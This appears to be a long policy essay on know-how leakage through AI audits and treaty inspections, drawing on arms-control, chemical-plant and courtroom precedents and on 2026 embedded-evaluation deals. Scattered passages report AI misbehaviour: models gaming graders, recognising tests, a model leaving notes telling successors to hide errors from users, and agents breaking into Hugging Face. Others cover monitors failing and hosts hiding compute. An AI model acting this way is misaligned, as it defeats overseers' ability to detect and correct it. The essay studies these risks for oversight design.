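MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, includes knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words. Knowledge that has simply not been put into words yet is a particular risk in an interview. An engineer may never have written down how she decides whether to restart a run, but if an inspector asks, she may produce a usable rule on the spot, and the inspector can take it home as explicit knowledge.

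### Short visits and long ones

On this evidence, an inspector should be able to learn explicit facts in a visit of a few days, but very little craft. She could learn both by working beside the host's engineers for months. A host should therefore assume that even a one-day inspector will remember any short, valuable fact she reads. Shortening her visit by a few days will protect the engineers' judgement but not the list of designs that worked.

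The evidence doesn't support a sharp boundary between short and long visits. In Collins's studies, the useful knowledge was sometimes a small physical habit that a visitor could pick up in an afternoon. Taylor's help at Los Alamos also suggests that conversation can transfer intuition quickly when both people already know the field. An inspector who has trained large models could learn more in three days of discussion than a lawyer would in three months.

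An inspector can pass on a setting or a failed design in a single phone call, but tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. If she only reports to the rival's engineers in conversation, she is a go-between, and in the laser study go-betweens were not enough. She could teach those engineers far more by working with them for months. A host worried about its tacit knowledge therefore has more reason to worry about where the inspector works next than about what she says in a debriefing.

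The evaluators embedded in AI companies in 2026 count as long-term visitors under this division. METR's staff at Anthropic assess the work and don't build the models, which should limit how much of the craft they acquire. Even so, an evaluator who stays for six months and interviews researchers every week has far more contact than most visitors in the laser study had.

Replacing a long placement with short visits would protect the host's tacit know-how, but inspectors would learn less from talking to staff. The host's explicit secrets would remain almost as exposed as before.

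### What chemical companies feared

The best discussion of know-how leaking through arms inspections comes from the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, allows international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for the US Congress, found that companies worried most about losing trade secrets. Much of their advantage lay in small, unpatented differences in temperature, timing or the order of steps. These details resemble hyperparameters because they are short and took a lot of work to find.

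The report describes several ways an inspector could learn a company's secrets. Instrument panels could show the exact temperature and pressure of a process, and labels on containers could identify a supplier. An engineer could work out the flow rate by combining a diagram of the pipes with what he saw. The report calls access to production records arguably the greatest risk. It also cites a study, done for the industry's trade association, that suggested a trained engineer could piece together a company's secrets from reports containing nothing that was secret by itself.

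An industrial-security expert told the Office of Technology Assessment that a visitor can learn a lot from a plant if he knows exactly what to look for. He said an inspector who intended to spy would arrive well informed about the target, with a long list of specific questions. Honest inspectors were also a concern, because colleagues talk about what they have seen and one of them might let something slip.

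Before the treaty took effect, governments rehearsed inspections at real plants and military sites. A study by EER Systems, a contractor to the US arms control agency, analysed more than 40 of these trials. In one, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the organisers tested the risk of espionage. They added a Monsanto chemical engineer who didn't know the plant to the inspection team and asked him to find out as much proprietary information as he could. He looked around and read the plant's records for two and a half days, and deduced enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

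The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that this may have been a worst case. The engineer had no inspection duties to distract him, and his escorts watched him less closely than the rest of the team. The exercise may be less extreme by the standards of an AI audit. An auditor of a training run spends all day reading records, which was only a small part of a chemical inspector's job, and she can study a configuration file for the audit and for a rival at the same time. The result is also only one engineer's success at one plant, and nobody asked a competitor to try using what he found.

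British trials were more encouraging. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that Britain held four trials at military facilities, where inspectors got access to a random selection of places. The British government concluded that even sites storing nuclear weapons could be inspected effectively this way. That conclusion was about buildings, though, and a random sample of a configuration file may still include the line the developer needs to keep secret.

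### What inspectors are known to have passed on

Fears of leaks by inspectors are much better documented than actual leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants run by competing companies and countries, has the longest experience. Western Europe and Japan were deeply concerned about commercial secrets when the agency began its work. By 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, no member country or plant operator had complained that the agency had compromised a trade secret. Greco describes the cases of alleged misconduct by agency staff as "few and not very significant".

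The lack of complaints is reassuring only if victims notice thefts. The paint-chemical maker Rohm and Haas spent more than five years investigating the theft of a secret latex formula before tracing it to an Australian competitor, and in that case there was a copied product to examine. There would be no such product if a rival used stolen know-how only to avoid some failed experiments.

If no leak occurs in n independent inspections, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a leak per inspection is below about 3/n. If victims detect and report only a fraction d of leaks, the limit rises to about 3/(n × d). For 1,000 inspections without a complaint, the limit is 0.3% if victims report every leak, but 3% if they report one in ten. At 3%, showing the log worth $18.5 million could cost the host up to $555,000 per inspection on average. Neither the number of inspections nor the one-in-ten reporting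 rate was measured. Nuclear inspectors mostly counted material, so the leak rate could be higher for people who read research records.

Some inspectors have passed on or gathered information they shouldn't have, but the known cases did not involve commercial know-how. In January 1999 American officials told The New York Times that US spies had worked undercover in the United Nations teams looking for weapons in Iraq. The spies were after Iraqi military and security secrets. This case confirms that a state may use an inspectorate as cover, which is the most relevant fear for a treaty between rivals. It is weak evidence about whether an inspector who doesn't work for a spy agency would sell what she remembered.

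In another case, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical treaty, announced in February 2020 that its investigators had found two former inspectors responsible for breaches of confidentiality. The breaches concerned its inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and did not expose any chemical company's process. The inspectors' supporters see them as whistleblowers who objected to how the organisation had handled the evidence.

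Other accusations remain unproven. In September 2012 Fereydoon Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who had survived an assassination attempt, said that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iranian officials have also suggested that information given to the agency helped killers find Iranian scientists. If that were true, the harm would have come from a list of names, which an inspector can remember as easily as a list of settings.

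There appears to be no public case of an arms inspector passing industrial know-how to a competitor. One plausible reason, given by the Office of Technology Assessment, is that spies have easier options. To use an inspection, a company or government must get its own person onto the right team at the right plant, whereas it can bribe or hire an employee who already knows the secret. In a 1992 survey of American companies, eight of the 11 chemical firms that replied reported a total of 21 attempts to steal their information. Current or former employees were involved in 37% of those incidents. The sample is tiny, and firms that had suffered a theft may have been more willing to reply, but the survey illustrates that inspectors are only one of many routes by which secrets can leak.

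A rival foreign state that can recruit few of the host's staff has fewer easy ways to get the know-how, so an inspection becomes more attractive to it. The estimate also depends on the inspector's motives. An evaluator from a firm that depends on the trust of several AI companies has a lot to lose from a leak, while an inspector who answers to a rival government may be rewarded for one.

### The missing measurement for AI

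No published study appears to have measured how much know-how leaks through audits of AI training runs. Embedded evaluation began only in October 2026, and any leak so far might take months to show up in a competitor's product, or might never show up. Estimates for AI therefore rely on the size of the records and on analogies with lasers, bombs and chemical plants.

A developer could improve on the analogies by repeating the Monsanto exercise with an old training run. An outside engineer would read the records for three days under normal audit rules, then write down everything she remembered. The developer would give her notes to one of two equally skilled teams, and both would try to train a small model to the same loss. If the team with the notes needed 20% less computation than the other, that saving would be a first measure of the know-how she had taken away. A second engineer who had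 spent three months with the developer's staff could join another team in person, to test how much practical skill a long placement transfers.

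## Asking only for the evidence a rule requires

An inspector will probably remember any short, valuable fact she reads, such as a training setting, but she can't leak one she never saw. The host and the inspectorate should therefore agree before the visit on which records the rule requires the host to show.

The host and inspector can first turn the rule into a claim that evidence could prove false. "This run used no more than 10²⁶ operations between 1 March and 30 April" can be checked because it specifies a run, a quantity and a period, whereas "The host does not train dangerously large models" is too vague. Next they list the kinds of evidence that could settle the claim and use the host's inventory to rank them by their value to a rival. The inspector starts with the least revealing item and moves to the next only if the claim remains unsettled. Both sides should write down beforehand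 which results justify going further, because they are unlikely to agree once one of them becomes suspicious.

### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. The inspector could calculate the total from the number of weights and training tokens, but she would then know both figures. She learns much less if she calculates what the chips could have done at full speed without a pause. If each chip performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 20,000 chips running for 30 days can perform at most

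20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The run passes whatever the model's design, and the host has revealed no training settings. The inspector needs only the type and number of chips and the dates. A rival may already know these roughly from purchase records, satellite images and the site's power supply.

Over 60 days the ceiling is 1.04 × 10²⁶, slightly above the limit, so the host now has to reveal something about its utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that went into useful arithmetic. That figure is a secret, but the host only has to show that it was low enough to stay within the limit.

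| Length of run | Most the 20,000 chips could do | Utilisation the host must show it did not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | none needed |
| 60 days | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 96% |
| 90 days | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | 64% |
| 120 days | 2.07 × 10²⁶ | 48% |
| 150 days | 2.59 × 10²⁶ | 39% |

Nobody would learn anything from hearing that a host's utilisation stayed below 96%. Meta, for example, reported about 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The 48% bound for a 120-day run is more informative, because a rival could reasonably have wondered whether the host exceeded it. A host at 40% utilisation would stay within the limit on a 120-day run but break it on a 150-day run.

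Evidence that utilisation is below a bound can reveal much more than that. The usual evidence is the model's size and a log of how many tokens the chips processed each second, from which an inspector could work out the exact utilisation. Software could instead measure utilisation and report only whether it was below the bound, as a later section describes.

The maximum speed also depends on how the chips store numbers. Many chips calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the figure of 10¹⁵ applies to 16-bit numbers and the host might have used 8-bit ones, the 30-day ceiling doubles to 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is too high to prove compliance. The host would then have to show which format it used, which would reveal a training setting, though not its most valuable one.

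A larger weakness is that the calculation covers only the chips the inspector knows about. A host could do half the training at a hidden site, copy the checkpoint over and declare the second half as a complete run. The inspector could ask for proof that the run began from random weights, but she could then work out how many weights the model has from the size of the proof file alone. She could rely instead on a registry of all the host's large computing sites. Asking for less evidence about the model makes the audit depend more on an honest count of chips.

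### A ban on certain training data

Suppose another rule forbids training on the genetic sequences of certain dangerous viruses. The inspector needs to check only that no sequence on an agreed list appears in the data for a particular run. Letting the inspector browse the data would reveal far more than that.

Reading a random sample works badly here because it can reveal the developer's data mixture while missing rare forbidden documents. From 30,000 documents labelled by source, an inspector could estimate each source's share of the mixture to within about half a percentage point. If only one document in a million is forbidden, her sample has about a 3% chance of including one.

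A search does better on both counts. The inspector brings the list, the host's computers compare it with all the data, and she sees the number of matches. If there are any, she reads only the matching documents. This protects the recipe, but a simple search will miss a sequence that someone has rewritten in a different notation.

The host might also run the search on a clean copy of the data and train on a different copy. If it handed over a commitment to the data before training, the inspector can confirm that the files being searched match that commitment. To check that the host trained on them, she can pick a short stretch of the run and have a computer repeat it from one checkpoint to the next. The computer needs the training code and settings, but she doesn't need to read them.

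### A claim about what training rewarded

Some claims have no number to compare with a limit. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research argues that a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently claim, among other things, that training gave the model no incentive for subversion. Apollo defines subversion as a model trying to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors.

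The claim would be in serious doubt if attempts that involved subversion tended to score higher during reinforcement learning than other attempts at the same task. An inspector could therefore start with the attempts that the host's monitoring software flagged, their scores, and the average score for each task. She doesn't need the learning rate, the layer design or the mixture of web text for this. If the flagged attempts scored above average, she would then examine the practice environment and the grader that produced those scores.

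This first step is only as reliable as the monitor. A monitor that failed to detect subversion would flag nothing, and the host would appear to have a perfect record. The inspector therefore has to test the monitor too, perhaps by planting examples of subversion among the ordinary attempts.

The inspector probably can't stop at one late checkpoint either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. To find out when such a change began, she has to compare several checkpoints. She also needs some of the training settings to interpret the attempts, as Apollo has pointed out. In this kind of audit, narrow questions can still protect the architecture and the pretraining recipe, but the host will have to expose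 much of its reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI offered its assessors

OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced on 16 November 2026, are an attempt to match access to particular questions. Each assessor gets only the checkpoints, code, data, monitoring systems and staff conversations it needs for its evaluation.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of the four claims they will test:

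1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The second claim is slightly weaker than the one Apollo Research proposed in October. Apollo wanted the tests to suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion, whereas OpenAI's version is only that the tests don't bring one out. OpenAI's version is easier to check, but a model could satisfy it by recognising the tests and behaving well during them.

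For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of interventions in training, and the behaviours its monitors had flagged. Researchers will be available to explain them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that Apollo will see relevant code and the results of reinforcement-learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. A claim about incentives requires roughly these records.

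According to the same report, access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Outsiders can't tell how broad the intellectual property exception is in practice until the assessors report how OpenAI used it.

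OpenAI set different limits for the other assessors. According to Mowshowitz, METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of selected tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will see a few models, unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs, but Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

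METR's arrangement seems the most useful model for a treaty. It limits the audit to one run, so the host knows roughly what it is exposing, but the assessors don't have to predict what they will find.

### Access levels and the Access–Risk Matrix

If every host and inspector had to negotiate such terms from scratch, audits would be slow and hard to compare. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three standard levels, each specifying a depth of access to the model and an amount of information about it.

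| Level | What evaluators can do and learn | Suggested use | Main leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read answers ("black-box" access), with minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | Low, because the model's internals stay hidden |
| AL2 | See some internal values ("grey-box" access), with substantial information | A significant jump in capability | Evaluators may work out architectural details, such as layer width |
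| AL3 | See all the internals and train the model further ("white-box" access), with comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Theft of weights, reverse engineering and exposure of training choices |

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can probably control the risk, a view they base largely on practice in other industries. They suggest temporary accounts, records of which files each person opened, confidentiality agreements and reading rooms on the host's premises. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Most of the suggested measures restrict what an evaluator can open or copy, and only the confidentiality agreement applies to what she remembers.

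The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they fit an audit of a training run less well. In the 30-day compute example, the inspector needs no access to the model, so even AL1 would give her too much. To check the claim about incentives, she needs extensive information about training but might only have to query the checkpoints. If the host granted AL3 to give her that information, she would also get access to the model's internals. It's better to decide separately on access to the model, information about it and time. Charnock and colleagues discuss the three separately before combining the first two into levels.

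In their Access–Risk Matrix, Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) start with seven categories of access risk: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. They match these risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

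An inspector who remembers a design and later describes it to a rival doesn't fit well into these categories. Accidental exposure is perhaps the closest if she reveals something unintentionally, but most of the others concern attacks on a model or a computer system. The severity ratings are expert judgements, not rates of observed leaks. Google supported the project, and both developers and evaluators took part. The matrix is most useful as a checklist before the host opens a new kind of access, but the host can't use it to decide whether to show a particular log.

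### What narrow questions miss

This approach assumes that the people who write the questions know what could go wrong, but some of the most important findings may concern behaviour no one thought to ask about. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An inspector who had agreed to ask only whether the model cheated on its coding tests would have had no reason to look for such notes.

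Apollo Research therefore argues for access equivalent to an employee's. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The example is strong evidence for inspecting training and internal use, but weaker evidence for unlimited access, because an inspector with a narrow right to read the agents' activity logs might also have found the problem. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome.

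METR similarly proposed in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat.

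OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Anthropic offers broader access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models. However, Anthropic does not allow its staff to share model architecture with METR.

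One practical objection to broad access is that a small team can't read everything an employee could open. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that METR's six people at Anthropic will spend most of their capacity just keeping up. The Hugging Face investigation offers some support for this objection. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. But these limits are also a reason to send more people and give them longer, and even a team that can read only a small part of the material benefits from choosing that part itself.

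GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose first author is also Charnock, argues that broad, employee-like access can come with stronger security controls than outside testing. This is plausible for files and weights, since the evaluator works on the developer's own systems. It's much less plausible for know-how, because someone allowed to open any file can memorise the best parts of many. The argument for broad access is therefore strongest when a company has chosen the evaluator and can hold her to a contract. A host admitting an inspector from a rival state has good reason to insist on narrow questions, even though hosts will sometimes use that limit to hide violations.

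A treaty could reduce that danger by adding a few randomly chosen records. Suppose the host sorts the records of a run into 40 folders, and at each visit the inspector opens four at random in addition to those the agreed questions require. The random draw exposes about 10% of the host's records and has a 10% chance of finding a violation recorded in only one folder. That chance is low, but the host can't know in advance which folders the inspector will open. If the penalty for cheating is more than ten times the gain, the host should expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. This works only if the host can't exempt its most valuable folders, since it could hide the violation in them.

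Inspectors can also ask for more than the original agreement allows and record the answer. Transluce may request further access during its six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal doesn't prove that the company broke a rule, because the company may be protecting a real secret. But if several assessors are refused access on the same subject, the people drafting the next agreement will know where the original questions were too narrow.

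## Supervising and rotating human inspectors

Narrow questions reduce the number of records inspectors open, but inspectors still have to read some. American lawyers have long read the secrets of their clients' competitors under supervision, because patent and copyright suits often depend on material that its owner would not willingly hand over.

### Inside a reading room

The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers much of Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for protecting secrets in patent cases. Before an outside expert can read the code, the side that wants her to read it must tell the code's owner where she works and which clients she has served in the past five years, and the owner can object. Anyone who works for a competitor, has worked for one, or expects to doesn't qualify as an expert.

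The owner then loads the source code onto a secured computer in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. The computer has no connection to the internet or to other machines. The expert can read and search the code there during business hours, but she may not copy any of it onto a device. The owner's staff may watch her, but only to make sure she doesn't record or copy anything. If she needs exact lines for a court filing, she asks for a printout of a limited portion. Her side keeps a list of everyone who has seen the code.

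Authors who sued OpenAI over copyright agreed to similar terms in September 2024 for inspecting the company's training data. Their lawyers and experts would go to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, show identification, sign a visitors' log and a confidentiality agreement, and leave phones and cameras outside the room. They could type notes on a separate computer that OpenAI supplied and copy them out under supervision at the end of each day, as long as the notes contained none of the training data.

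An AI inspectorate could adopt these steps almost unchanged, and they would make it very hard to carry off the weights, the data or the full code. They would protect short secrets much less. Control over printouts matters a great deal in a lawsuit because a court needs the exact lines as evidence, but a rival laboratory can use a one-sentence description. An inspector banned from copying data into notes could still write "constant learning rate, cut near the end", because that copies no line of any file.

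The host will therefore want to read the inspector's notes before she takes them out of the building. This weakens the audit, because the notes show what she suspects, and a host that reads them in the evening can prepare an explanation overnight. A colleague from the inspectorate who takes no part in the audit could check the notes instead and remove any figure that the rule doesn't require. The notes could also stay on the site in a cabinet with two locks, one for the host and one for the inspectorate. The inspector could then consult them on her next visit, but she couldn't compare them directly with her notes from another host.

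Escorts raise a similar problem, since someone standing behind the inspector can read her search terms. One compromise, suggested by the model order's limit on watching, is to seat the escort where he can see her hands and the desk but not the screen, while software keeps a sealed record of the files she opens. The two sides would unseal the record only if the host later alleged a leak.

A reader also depends heavily on the owner's equipment. In separate lawsuits against OpenAI, the New York Times and the Daily News searched its training data on virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one machine. The lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered much of the material,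 but without the folder structure and file names that made it usable. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that they had requested. A daily encrypted backup in the two-lock cabinet would protect an inspector's work from this kind of accident.

Reviewing code is slow even in a well-run inspection room. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, an inspector would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read 200,000 lines of training code. She can use analysis software or an AI model only if the host installs it. A host that refuses to install good search tools may lose some secrecy, because she then has to read more files to find the same line.

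### When another government reads the code

Microsoft has let governments read parts of its source code since 2003, mainly to reassure them that it contains no backdoors. Britain negotiated a closer arrangement with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where British staff examined its code. Huawei employed the staff, so in one sense its secrets stayed inside the company. The staff also held British security clearances, which gave the government reason to believe their reports.

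In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that staff still couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Someone auditing a training run could likewise spend months on files that the host never used. The commitments and partial reruns described earlier address this problem, and without them, inspecting code in a reading room proves little about the run.

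The closest case to an inspection by a rival state comes from Russia. *HP Enterprise let Russia scrutinize cyberdefense system used by Pentagon* (Schectman, Volz and Stubbs, 2017) reported that the American company had let Echelon, a Moscow firm working for a Russian defence agency, review the code of ArcSight, a program that alerts organisations to cyberattacks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that the review took place under close supervision at one of its research centres outside Russia, and that no code left the premises. Former American intelligence officials and former ArcSight employees told the reporters that the review could still have helped Moscow find weaknesses. The reporters found no attack that anyone could trace to such a review.

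Another American firm, Symantec, had stopped allowing these reviews because it doubted that the laboratory doing them was independent enough of the Russian government. The laboratory's independence seems a better place to look for the danger than the movement of files. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's precautions controlled that movement, but its critics were worried about what Echelon's experts would learn.

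### Conduct rules for chemical inspectors

Arms inspectorates rely on rules of conduct as well as locked rooms. The fullest example comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which follows the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every post has a written description of how much confidential information its holder may see. Staff share confidential information only with colleagues who need it, and the organisation considers how well each person has kept secrets when it assesses their work.

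Inspectors may ask only for what their mandate requires. They must not record anything they come across that is unrelated to compliance. This rule makes sense in a chemical plant, where an inspector may walk past many unrelated processes on the way to one tank. It is harder to apply to a configuration file, because an inspector could argue that nearly every line bears on how the host trained the model. The inspectorate would need to list the relevant fields in advance.

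The annex also covers inspectors after they leave. They may never disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, and each signs a personal secrecy agreement that lasts for her employment and five years afterwards. If the half-life of 7.4 months given earlier is about right, a secret would keep only 0.4% of its value after five years, so the agreement would last long enough for most AI methods. It might be too short for a method that rivals are slow to rediscover. The annex does not restrict where former inspectors may work, so an inspector could join a chemical company the month after she leaves, provided she disclosed nothing confidential.

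States have some say over who inspects them. The organisation must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there, and the convention also lets a state refuse a proposed inspector. A host in an AI treaty would surely want the same right, but if it could refuse without limit, it could turn away everyone who knew how to find a violation. The treaty could cap refusals at, say, a quarter of the proposed inspectors.

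Under the site rules, the host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect them, but it must still demonstrate compliance. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that get the job done and consider the host's suggestions at any stage of the visit. For individual sites, the two sides agree in writing which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see and where confidential papers will stay. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one facility can stay locked up there.

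An AI host could use such an agreement to settle the layout of the reading room, the search tools and how notes are handled before anyone is under suspicion. The agreement would have to change often because a laboratory may replace its training code between inspections, whereas chemical plants run for decades with much the same pipes.

### METR's confidentiality policy

METR, which has 6 people inside Anthropic and agreements with OpenAI, has had to invent its own rules, whereas the OPCW writes rules for an organisation of states. METR said in February 2026, before the first embedded assessment, that it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only a few named colleagues may see. Document titles and channel names start with the level, so staff don't have to remember it.

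METR applies its strictest rules to information about unreleased models. It gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. They call the model's developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its output, and they work on a private copy of METR's analysis code that colleagues can't open.

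Much of the policy concerns slips in conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They learn that a denial can also reveal information. If an evaluator says that METR has no access to one model, her listener learns something about the others. The policy also discourages remarks such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task", because a listener may guess that they rest on private knowledge. It warns about meeting titles that appear on the screen outside a conference room, and discourages betting on public prediction markets where staff may have inside knowledge. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them afterwards.

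These measures cost little and hardly weaken an audit. METR says they mainly address leaks in conversation and through its computers, and that limiting who knows what also reduces the risk from a dishonest employee. The measures can't do much about knowledge that shapes a person's judgement. An evaluator who has seen a design fail at Anthropic may steer a discussion at OpenAI away from it without mentioning Anthropic, and perhaps without realising why. American courts take this problem seriously. In *FTC v. Exxon* (1980), a federal appeals court observed that even well-intentioned people find it very difficult to keep what they have learned out of their thinking.

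Siloing can also weaken review within the evaluation firm. Other evaluators with experience of similar models are best placed to spot a mistake in an assessment, but the policy may prevent them from reading the evidence.

### What the companies asked for in October 2026

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to two anonymous people familiar with the talks. One of them described proposed measures under which company employees would observe the evaluators as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one laboratory could not work at another at the same time.

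Under later agreements, Anthropic gave METR's team office space and company hardware, according to NDTV. OpenAI will do the same for Transluce. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Company hardware is a strong protection against copying, and it hinders the evaluators little unless they need software that the company won't install. Transluce can use some of its own tools.

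Observers are more of a burden, and their effect depends on what they observe. In a reading room, an observer mostly watches someone scroll through material. In an interview, the observer hears an employee describe problems that the employer may not want to discuss, and the employee knows the observer is listening. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter whose requests included protection from retaliation.

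OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research have a similar effect without putting anyone in the room. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, the US broadcaster NPR reported. An unapproved engineer who wanted to tell them that a monitor had been switched off for a week could do so only with her employer's knowledge. OpenAI's approved list may protect some know-how, since it can leave out the researchers who understand the architecture best. But a written list of forbidden topics could protect that too, and would still let employees talk to the assessors alone about everything else. Such a list would depend on the assessors' honesty, but the company already depends on that when it lets them read the code.

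The ban on simultaneous postings would not stop an evaluator from finishing at one company on Friday and starting at its rival on Monday. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which a ban covering whole organisations would have ruled out. If the companies adopted a ban, it must therefore apply to individuals, and its value depends on how well METR keeps the two teams apart.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises a similar gap in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. Its checklist question on employment covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so the answer can be no for someone who left a competitor last month or holds a job offer from one. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November report on Anthropic, where the checklist answer was no even though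 one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR appears to have disclosed the talks, since Bak-Coleman's link goes to the report's disclosures section. He recommends the practice of scientific journals such as the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman is concerned that evaluators could be biased by the prospect of a job at the company they evaluate. Taking such a job would not expose the company's know-how to a rival, but leakage would be a concern if someone evaluating OpenAI were discussing a job with Anthropic. The model order for patent cases addresses this risk by excluding anyone who expects to join a competitor.

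Ownership can create a similar conflict. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement because of it. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has learned anything from it. But a host that vets individual evaluators and not their employer's shareholders could miss a rival's ownership stake.

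### Rotation in a toy model

Inspector rotation means replacing inspectors at set intervals so that none stays long with one host. Rotation should limit how much know-how any one person can take away, but it also increases the number of people who take some. A toy model shows when rotation is worthwhile, though its numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that the host's records together are worth 1 to a rival. The inspectorate can send two permanent inspectors who each see everything, or twelve who each see a sixth. The amount of reading is the same, since 12 × 1/6 = 2. Each inspector has a 1% chance of leaking whatever she saw. If a share f of the records is worth f^k to a rival, the expected loss from n inspectors is

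n × 0.01 × f^k.

The exponent k describes how quickly the value grows as a person sees more.

| How value grows with the share seen | k | Two inspectors who see everything | Twelve who see a sixth each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One glimpse gives away everything | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| In proportion to the share | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| With the square of the share | 2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

Internal tools probably belong near the bottom row, because a rival needs to understand many parts before any of them is much use. A log of failed experiments is close to the middle row, since each failure a rival can skip saves it roughly the same amount. A new kind of layer that can be described in one sentence belongs in the top row if all twelve inspectors come across it. The 0.12 in that row is slightly too high, because a second leak of the same secret adds nothing. The chance that at least one of the twelve inspectors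 leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%.

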